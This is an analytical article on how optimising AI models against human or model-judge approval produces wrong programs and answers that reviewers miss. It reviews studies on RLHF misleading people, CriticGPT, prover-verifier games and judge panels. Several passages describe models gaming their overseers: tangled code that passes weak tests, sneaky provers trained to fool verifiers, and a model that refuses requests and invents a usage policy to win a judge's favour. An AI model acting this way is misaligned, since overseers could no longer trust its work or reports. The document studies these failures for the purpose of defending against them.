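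Each reviewer rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict at full confidence earned $9 and a wrong one $1. Answering "unsure" paid $2, the same as a wrong verdict at 75% confidence, so a reviewer in doubt could guess at that confidence without risking a lower payment. In ordinary code review, a reviewer in doubt can instead ask the author a question or send the diff back. This difference may matter for the result, because students gave 75% confidence, not 100%, to most of the additional wrong programs they approved after the model was trained.

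### A reward made of two easy tests

Wen and colleagues trained the policy on a proxy for the students' approval, because reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than ten people can give and no set of human ratings of programs was large enough to train a reward model. To design the proxy, they ran a pilot study of how their reviewers judged programs. The reviewers relied heavily on their own tests, an average of 2.4 per program, and kept the inputs simple. The researchers therefore rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed.

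This stand-in agreed fairly well with the human verdicts. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two reviewers and 0.49 between the reviewers and the full test suite. Some of that agreement comes from correct programs, which pass the two tests by definition and which reviewers tend to approve. Recall depends only on the wrong programs, and a correlation of 0.59 over all programs doesn't establish that the wrong ones that pass the two tests are also the ones people approve.

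As with most coding agents, the checker used in training was separate from the people who later reviewed the work. But the researchers deliberately built this checker to imitate the reviewers' habits, which probably made the effect larger than it would be with an unrelated checker.

### Reviewers missed more bugs but tried as hard

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, on problems both models got wrong | 29.6% | 47.9% |
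| Recall on the same problems | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| Share of all verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The miss rate counts only problems that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, a model that learned to solve the easy problems would have wrong programs only for the hard ones, and its bugs might look harder to find just because the tasks were harder. The restriction also makes the sample small. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 problems from those where both models were right or both were wrong, and balanced the two groups, which implies about 100 wrong programs per model. At that sample size, a rise of 18.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 32 points.

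The study's p-value of 0.049 is for each reviewer's overall error rate, which also counts rejections of correct programs. It comes from a paired t-test, which compares each reviewer's error rate on the starting model's programs with their error rate on the trained model's. According to a footnote, the researchers focused on a different set of questions earlier in the study and later reweighted the results. Because the p-value is so close to the customary threshold of 0.05, another reasonable weighting might have put it above that threshold. But nine of the ten reviewers made more errors on the trained model's programs, and if training had made no difference, nine or more would have done so only about 1% of the time.

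Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. But both average times were close to the ten-minute limit, so it is unclear whether a reviewer with an hour would have missed the same bugs.

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Mistaken verdicts rose by almost exactly the same amount, 14.4 points. Together these figures imply that, out of every 100 programs, the students approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more correct ones than before. (Any extra approval of a correct program would have raised the approval rate and lowered the error rate, so the two could not have risen equally.)

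This is worse than the worked example, in which rewarding approval made the agent's code cleaner even as recall fell. Here the code got no cleaner, so a larger share of the approved programs was wrong. This is slightly puzzling, because every correct program passes the two easy tests and many wrong ones don't, so the reward should have favoured correct programs. Perhaps the model couldn't solve many of the problems at all. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the reward can only favour some wrong programs over others.

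### How the wrong programs got past the students

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' explanations of their verdicts to find out why they missed more bugs. The clearest reason was that the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer typically wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. Reviewers wrote these tests during the study, so the model had not seen them in training. One reviewer was certain a program was correct after it passed four such tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full suite.

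The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one part of the job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths run through a program. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the problem was to decide whether two parallel lines can cover a given set of points. The starting model's program had a clear structure, and reviewers could see by reading it that it failed to handle one condition. The trained model's program was full of tangled, nested conditions, so reviewers relied on testing instead, and it passed all three of their tests. On the full test suite, it passed only 32.6% of the tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.1%. The trained model's program starts by answering "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is wrong if all three lie on one line.

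As a shortcut, the students also often looked first for code that would crash on unusual input, such as a reference to an item beyond the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. In another published example, a magician hides a bone under the cup at position 1 and then swaps cups on a table with holes. If the bone is ever over a hole, it falls in and stays there. The starting model's program could read past the end of a list, which reviewers noticed easily. The trained model's program did not have this flaw and passed both tests they wrote. But it checks for a hole only after each swap, so it can give the wrong answer if there is a hole under the bone's starting position. Like the billing function that silently falls back to a default date, it runs without an error and is wrong in a case that few people would think to test.

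Training predictably removed crashes and failures on simple inputs, since these lost the model its reward. The unreadable code is harder to explain, because readability doesn't affect test results and so the reward didn't directly favor tangled code. The tangles may be a by-product of adding special cases until the easy tests pass, as the rule about three points suggests, or of a length limit during training (discussed below). The examples don't show how many of the extra misses each of these changes caused.

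### Paying only for correct programs

Reinforcement learning might make a model's bugs harder to spot whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the model again with an oracle reward, given only when a program passed all of a problem's tests, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. This time the model solved more problems. The miss rate rose much less than it had under the two-test reward, and the reviewers' confidence became a better guide to whether a program was correct.

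The two rewards differ only in coverage, with one running the two easiest tests and the other running all of them. For a team choosing a coding agent, this suggests asking the developer how thorough the training tests were. An agent trained on a thin test suite learns to pass the sort of test a hurried reviewer would write, and a thorough suite makes this less likely, as in the worked example.

Wen and colleagues also tried to find the wrong programs without reviewers, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs written by a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. This fits the idea that selection can produce hard-to-find bugs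 without intent, since a probe can't detect the bug if the model has no internal sign that its program is wrong. The evidence is weak, though, because the probe may have been a poor match for this model. In practice, a tool that catches deliberate sabotage may not help with optimized diffs.

### The question-answering half and its critics

The rest of the study used reading comprehension. A different model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. After the model was trained with a reward model based on ratings of this kind of argument, their miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With a reward model based on general chatbot ratings, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy barely changed in either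 case, but it was better at inventing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

These effects are larger than the one in programming and statistically firmer, with a p-value of 0.003 for each reward model, but the training behind them had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had meant to build on the study and examined its code after getting odd results. They found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o, when asked, judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question 86% to 88% of the time. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't detect when it had. Training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues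 reran the original training, the resulting models picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then fixed the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original version.

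Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. Their results don't quite support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return. The new model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the change, and they did not test these separately.

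Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the human study, which is a bigger gap for the question of recall. They showed that the repaired model was right more often, but it was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and nobody measured whether people would catch those wrong answers more or less often than the starting model's.

### What the critique means for the programming result

The programming experiment had milder versions of the same faults. The training code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which removed text from 30% to 35% of the problems, and it also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have taught the model to write denser code so its programs would fit. A model that sees only part of a description might also add branches to cover whatever the missing part could require. Either effect would help explain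 the unreadable programs, which the reward alone doesn't explain well.

In their critique, Chandna and colleagues did not test this by rerunning the programming training without the limits. They downloaded the starting model, confirmed that it solved about 35% of the APPS test problems, roughly what the original study had found, and measured how much text the limits cut off. They describe a tight computing budget, and a single run of the repaired question-answering experiment used eight high-end GPUs for about three days.

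There are reasons to think the limits were not the main cause. Running a program on two tests is a weak check, but the result still depends on whether the program is right, unlike the score from a reward model that never sees the passage. Wen and colleagues also mention no change to the limits for the oracle-reward run, and if that run used the same ones, then the limits alone don't produce a large rise in the miss rate. The critics themselves write, in a version of their article on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect in programming.

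In a reply in the same post, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as a deliberate imitation of flawed supervision. They argue that a reward model that doesn't see the passage is a fair stand-in for a hurried human judge, who can't check a long article either. They add that shortening inputs is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have to do it. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that intent is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the missing ones. They also note that human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help in checking the arguments.

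The critics have the better case that this was not a standard RLHF pipeline, since a developer who found that most training questions couldn't be answered from the text provided would treat it as a bug. But that argument is mainly about how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The programming result bears on whether rewarding a model for passing weak checks can shift its defects towards ones that people miss. The weak two-test reward is the condition under study for that question, and Wen and colleagues described it openly in the paper.

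Chandna and colleagues do not deny the general risk. One of them, Carroll, also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studies models trained on simulated users' feedback and argues that such training gives a model an incentive to manipulate susceptible users.

### What carries over to code review

The programming experiment is reasonable evidence that optimization can lower human recall, but the 18-point drop shouldn't be applied to a software team. That figure comes from one small model, ten reviewers and a reward designed to resemble those reviewers. Experiments with model judges, described below, found a similar effect, which makes it less likely that this result was a fluke of the sample.

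The students' task also differed from code review in ways that could raise or lower the figure. They judged short, self-contained programs, whereas a reviewer of a diff has to know how the change affects code elsewhere. They were also looking for errors and earned more for finding them. Reviewers with ordinary instructions caught only 12% of the planted password flaws in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, and recall that starts that low can't fall by 18 points. The students' 70% is closer to what a team might measure in a careful audit and be tempted to rely on.

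The model was also weak, solving only about a third of its problems before training. Current coding agents would solve far more of them, but the experiment gives no basis for predicting whether their remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to see.

If an agent's training rewarded it for passing tests similar to a company's own, a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be for a programmer's code. This matters because most companies run an automated test suite before a reviewer opens the diff, and a reviewer who sees that everything passed will probably read less suspiciously. The students unknowingly relied on this weaker evidence when they checked the programs with the same kind of simple inputs that the reward had used. Trying large numbers or odd cases, such as a hole under the first cup, would have checked behavior that the two easy tests were less likely to have covered.

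## Bugs and wrong solutions made hard to find on purpose

In two experiments that OpenAI published in the summer of 2024, people and models deliberately tried to hide bugs, which nobody in the student experiment did. The models are now old, but the experiments bear on how much recall depends on the way someone picked the test bugs and on whether a checker can recover once a policy has learned to get past it, both of which a team with a baseline figure needs to know.

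### Bugs that had to beat a critic first

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on what is wrong with an answer to a programming question. They needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors described each bug as though they had found it in code review, then ran a model critic on the altered code. They were supposed to check that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries and, if it didn't, to come up with a trickier one. In the paper's illustration, a line that creates n separate lists is replaced by a shorter, ordinary-looking line that creates n references to a single list, so a change to any of them changes them all.

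The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team. So bugs that got past a model seem to have been harder for people to find too. The baseline remains an upper bound for an agent trained against a model judge only if this is true. However, the evidence from the research team is only an impression, without numbers.

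For comparison, McAleese and colleagues used bugs from ordinary labelling work, in which a rater had given a ChatGPT answer a low score and pointed out a clear fault. These bugs are more natural than the inserted ones, since a model made them unprompted, but a person had already caught each of them. Contractors more often judged human reviews of this code to be comprehensive, meaning that the review left out no clear and severe problem. They also rated the bugs as less severe, which complicates the comparison slightly, because a review that misses a severe bug isn't comprehensive, while one that misses a mild bug may still be. The inserted bugs may therefore be less well hidden than the gap suggests.

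The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT with only a prompt. The paper charts the three catch rates without printing their values, so a team can't quote a recall figure from it. The printed numbers are for preferences, which can't stand in for recall because they also reflect style and general usefulness. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that had already been caught.

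More time might have helped the students in the earlier experiment, but lack of time doesn't seem to have been the contractors' main problem. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' shortfall first to short reviews with few comments, second to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and third to how hard the bugs were to see.

### Four recall figures for the same reviewers

The worked example can show how much the choice of bugs matters. In it, 80% of the defective diffs were easy to catch and had a 10% chance of approval, and the other 20% were hard to catch and had a 90% chance.

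Suppose a test set contains only bugs that one reviewer caught, and a second reviewer with the same habits is tested on it. Easy bugs make up 97% of the set, and the second reviewer's recall is 88%. If the set instead keeps only bugs that a reviewer with those habits misses at least once in three independent tries, recall is 52%. The reviewer catches an easy bug 90% of the time, so an easy bug stays in the set with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, while a hard bug almost always stays. About half the bugs in the set are therefore hard.

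| Bugs in the test set | Share that are hard | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Those that one reviewer caught | 3% | 88% |
| All of the agent's defective diffs | 20% | 74% |
| Those missed at least once in three tries | 48% | 52% |
| Those that passed one round of approval | 69% | 35% |

The one-in-three rule lowers recall by 22 points, even though it is a mild filter that more than a quarter of the easy bugs survive. Recall on a set built to be hard therefore probably understates what the same reviewers would catch in an ordinary agent's code, and recall on already-caught bugs overstates it. Inserted bugs are still not the worst case, because in the example a single round of training on approval lowers recall more than the contractors' filter does.

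A model's ordinary errors can also be very hard to find if the task is hard enough. In a side experiment with no planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems until they had pairs in which one program passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and a model's critique did not help them significantly. Recall could therefore fall simply because a team gives its agent harder work than its programmers used to do.

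In another side experiment, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted false complaints. But the pattern fits the earlier point that a second checker helps only if its errors differ from the first one's.

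CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the bugs inserted for its training. On the already-caught bugs, a version without the final search step could be less comprehensive than plain ChatGPT, although it had beaten ChatGPT on the inserted ones. That version also made fewer claims overall, including fewer false ones. So a checker's rank on one collection of bugs may not hold on another.

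### From CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that can search the whole code base and run code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. OpenAI gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

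They also tested it on known bugs in OpenAI's own code, some of it written by people and some by Codex, the company's coding agent. Recall was consistently higher on the human-written code, and on the agent's code it dropped faster when the reviewer had less computing time. This is direct evidence that recall measured on human-written code can overstate recall on an agent's code. The reason is unclear, because the two kinds of code may have come from different kinds of task and the test didn't isolate the effect of training. An earlier model reviewer had flagged every bug in the set and a person had confirmed it, so both recall figures are probably too high, as in the first row of the table.

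Trębacz and colleagues worry that Codex could learn to avoid its own reviewer, since both are the same underlying model. They write that there is no clean way to measure this, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth acting on in agent-written and human-written code. 46% of its comments on fully agent-written pull requests led to a code change, compared with 53% on human ones. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But these percentages cover only bugs that the reviewer commented on. If the agent had learned to write bugs that the reviewer overlooks, the reviewer would comment less often, but the share of comments that led to a change could stay the same.

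### Training a prover against a verifier

In OpenAI's other 2024 experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained two language models, a policy and a checker, against each other on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The policy, called the prover, writes step-by-step solutions. The checker, a much smaller model called the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The prompt gives the prover either a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

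Each round has two phases:

1. The researchers train the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, so that it learns to score the right one higher.
2. They hold the verifier fixed and train the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem the prover writes a batch of solutions. Any solution that scores no better than the batch average gets a flat penalty. Each of the others earns the amount by which it beat the average if it fits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't.

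The round ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions are as convincing to the verifier as the helpful role's correct ones were. Both models then restart from their original weights, but the verifier's training data now include solutions that fooled the previous version.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the only stable outcomes of this game are those in which the verifier accepts every helpful solution and rejects every wrong one. The verifier would then have 100% recall against an opponent trying to lower it. But the proof assumes the prover can be any function, which isn't true of real models, so it doesn't guarantee this result for training in practice.

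The verifiers became harder to fool. To check that this wasn't a side effect of having one model play both roles, the researchers used three different rewards to train new provers that played only the sneaky role, and set them against the verifiers from each round. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round, but the attacks generally took longer to succeed.

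The wrong solutions that still got through became subtler. In an early one, the prover rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade" before giving its answer. In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution is orderly and, as with the silent default date, sound apart from one error. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 when the right figure is 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

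### How well people judged the solutions

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.

As a comparison, the researchers had also trained a prover on correct answers alone, with no verifier. Its accuracy rose a great deal, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became close to unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. In the student experiment, an oracle reward did much less damage than a thin test suite. The mathematics result suggests that an oracle reward isn't always enough to protect recall, since it does nothing to keep the work readable. (The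 errors here include rejections of correct solutions, so the doubling isn't a doubling of the miss rate.)

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately with each round, and they needed less time. By the end they judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and it solved many more problems than that model had. Training the prover to convince a small model had also made its solutions easier for people to follow, even though the people had not been retrained.

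By contrast, people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend. Practice should have improved their accuracy and hidden part of the decline, but fatigue could have caused a decline by itself. Accuracy was fairly high throughout.

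### Retraining the checker as a countermeasure

A team whose agent has learned to get past review could collect the bugs that got through and use them to train its reviewers or its model judge. In the worked example, reviewers who learn to look for silent fallbacks miss 30% of the hard defects instead of 90%, which brings recall back up from 35% to 76%. If the agent keeps learning from what these reviewers approve, recall falls to 73% after another round and levels off at 70%, rather than the 10% it would reach without the training. The gain lasts as long as the agent doesn't find a third kind of defect that gets past review. The small verifiers in the mathematics experiment needed several rounds because the provers kept finding new ways to fool them.

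Those verifiers had an advantage most teams lack, because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem. For code, a team would have to get its labels from a stronger test suite or from bugs that surface after release, which leaves out the bugs nobody ever finds. Having a model judge commit to its own answer first, a remedy discussed below, requires no such labels.

The relative size of the two models also mattered. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If they are right, a company that uses the same model to write and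 review code, as OpenAI does with Codex, may gain less from retraining than one that uses different models.

A different reward for the prover caused another failure. The helpful and sneaky roles developed distinct styles, and the researchers think the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the error. Reviewers who train on examples of an agent's bad diffs could make the same mistake if all the bad examples look alike.

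Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to an ordinary approval reward, in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only by the verifier's score. Against a verifier that hadn't yet seen such attacks, the prover's accuracy eventually dropped below 20%. Retraining the verifier generally postponed this collapse, and at some sizes prevented it for the full 8,000 steps. But in the flawed pilot study, people were not significantly better at judging solutions from later rounds than from the first. Retraining a model judge may therefore make it harder to fool without helping the person who reads the diff afterward. The rise in human accuracy in the main experiment came from a reward that also depended on whether the answer was right.

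### What legible answers cost

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained on correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original figures as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. The gap was wider in the paper's reproduction with Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model, at 22.3% and 57.0%. A developer who wants reviewable work might reasonably refuse to give up that many correct solutions to get it.

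Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. They train the first, the solver, only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. In testing, the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time, so overall accuracy, at 56.9%, was practically the same as the solver's. Kim and Lee note that the original loss may also have had another cause, since the provers had no room to reason before they started writing the solution.

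The translations were not tested on people, and the paper reports only that they generally became shorter and better structured. The important cases for recall are the 43% of problems that the solver got wrong, because a faithful translator then has to present a wrong answer. The training penalizes the translator for making these answers especially convincing, but nobody has measured whether a person would catch more or fewer of the errors after translation.

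The idea would be harder to apply to diffs. A program can confirm that two solutions to a word problem end in the same number, but a translator for code would have to preserve everything the code does, including in edge cases such as 29 February, and checking that it had would require another review.

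## Models trained to win a model judge's approval

Few developers can pay people to read every output during training, so many use a second model as the judge. A model judge also makes changes in recall easier to measure because it can grade thousands of outputs. The students saw only about a hundred wrong programs from each model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models to win a judge's approval and tracked how many wrong answers the judge accepted. The main experiment uses mathematics answers. The code results are weaker and come from selecting outputs without training the model.

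### A model that approves its own answers

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote and judged answers to grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model, prompted to act as a strict grader, then received only a question and one answer, and approved or rejected the answer. Zhou paired an approved answer with a rejected one to the same question and trained the model to prefer the approved one, a method called direct preference optimization. A hidden answer key recorded which answers were right, but neither the judge nor the training used it.

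On 1,319 separate test questions, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge's recall, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 35% to 9%. It approved about 96% of correct answers both before and after training. In longer runs of five rounds, approval levelled off at around 90% and accuracy still didn't improve.

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training might have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's miss rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test with larger models, each judging its own answers, the miss rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion model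 had the best recall of the three before training and the worst afterward, so baseline recall didn't predict which judge would do best on the trained models' answers. The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy and, on average, shorter than the earlier ones, but their arithmetic was wrong.

Accuracy didn't rise, which is odd because the judge approved correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the model had copied the answers that passed, as in the worked example, its accuracy would have risen from 21% to 28% in one round. The pairing probably explains why it didn't. When all four answers to a question are wrong, all the model can learn from a pair is which wrong answer passes, and at 20% accuracy this must have been the case for many questions.

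As a control, Zhou trained the model on the answer key instead of the judge's verdicts. In this comparison, training on the judge raised approval by 14 percentage points with no gain in accuracy. Training on the key raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between approval and accuracy by less than one point. The inflation therefore seems to come from the approval reward, not from preference training in general. However, the control may have trained on fewer examples, because a question whose four answers are all wrong gives no preference pair under the answer key.

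### Judges that took no part in the training

Zhou showed the same answers to other judges to test whether they would also approve the ones the training judge approved. The panel in the last row approves an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama judges all approve it.

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate after training | Approval of correct minus approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
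| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 31 points, then 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 36 points, then 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 38 points, then 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 21 points, then 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 27 points, then 8 |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% | 31 points, then 9 |

Every judge missed more wrong answers than before, including judges from other developers and one that was over three times the policy's size. The Llama judge's miss rate rose the least, but it also approved fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), so it ended up almost as poor as the others at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

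A model trained to win one judge's approval doesn't always win another's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the trained model's scores from that judge kept rising, but its scores from the large judge eventually fell. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, the trained model learned a trick that also fooled the large judge. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and added a note praising the refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing. These tasks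 have no answer key, so the experiment doesn't measure recall, but it suggests that training with a better judge can leave faults that are harder for other judges to catch.

### Why more judges with the same blind spot help little

Suppose that in the worked example, three reviewers with the same habits check each defective diff separately, and a diff goes through only if all three approve. Each reviewer misses 26% of the defects, so if their errors were independent, the panel would miss 1.8%. But each misses 90% of the hard defects, so all three miss 73% of those, and the panel misses 15% of defects overall. After the agent has trained for one round on a single reviewer's approval, the panel misses about half of the defects.

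Zhou proves a more general version. The proof assumes that each judge's chance of approving a wrong answer depends on how plausible the answer looks and never falls as plausibility rises. It also assumes that, for answers of equal plausibility, the judges err independently. The panel then misses at least as many wrong answers as it would if the judges' errors were independent overall, and usually more. The proof also covers majority votes and any other rule under which an extra approval never counts against an answer. Under all these rules, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's miss rate and generally raises it.

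The proof depends on all the judges responding to the same kind of plausibility. It wouldn't apply to a panel in which one member reads the code and another runs it on unusual inputs, because a program can look right and still crash. In the mathematics experiment, the three judges' errors were correlated, but after training the panel failed mainly because each judge had become so easy to fool. If the judges had erred independently, each at its own rate, the panel's miss rate would have been 24% before training and 47% afterward, compared with actual rates of 44% and 55%.

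When the panel's approval was used as the reward, the panel's miss rate on the 128-question sample rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Similarly, in the worked example, one round of training on a single reviewer's approval raises an outside reviewer's miss rate to 65%, but one round on the approval of all three raises it to 90%, because almost no easy defect gets past three people.

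Judges also share errors when nobody has trained a model against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two replies and compared their mistakes. Ten open-model judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges.

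*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise report that models' errors grow more alike as the models get better. The second paper also found more shared errors among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as those from one company. Using a second judge from another vendor may therefore add less independence than a team expects. Adding five small open models to six leading ones did increase independence, doubling the panel's effective size. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

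### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject if unsure, it still missed 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. The miss rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and could approve only if the two answers matched. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases. Hiding it gave almost the same result on the full test set, where the judge missed about 1% of wrong answers and approved 97% of correct ones.

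A judge that reaches its answer independently approves a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it had worked independently, it could have missed at most 7%. It missed 72% even when told to recompute, so it was still relying on the answer it was shown. Zhou calls this anchoring.

Zhou credits the improvement to having the judge commit to its own answer first, but the new procedure also replaced the judge's opinion with a mechanical match. An anchored judge can rationalize approving an answer that differs from its own, and the matching rule prevents this. Because both changes were made at once, the drop to 1% can't be credited to the order alone.

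The fix also needs a judge that can solve problems the author gets wrong. Here the judge had that advantage because the author had to reply in a rigid format with little room to reason. The author got 20% right, while the same model got 93% right when it solved the problems as a judge. A reviewer checking a coding agent's work on a hard task may not have this advantage.

The matching procedure also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

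### Choosing the best of 16 programs

For code, Zhou didn't train a model against the judge. Qwen3-1.7B, an even smaller model, used full reasoning this time and wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The same model then judged the programs, and hidden unit tests determined which were actually correct.

With one program per problem, 27% of the programs were correct and the judge approved about 47%. When the judge picked its top choice from 16 programs, only 29% of its choices were correct but it approved 88% of them, so at least two-thirds of the programs it approved were wrong. It approved at least 83% of the wrong programs it had chosen, compared with about 45% of wrong programs in a test without selection. A developer can therefore eliminate most of the judge's recall without any training by generating many diffs and submitting the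 one the judge ranks highest.

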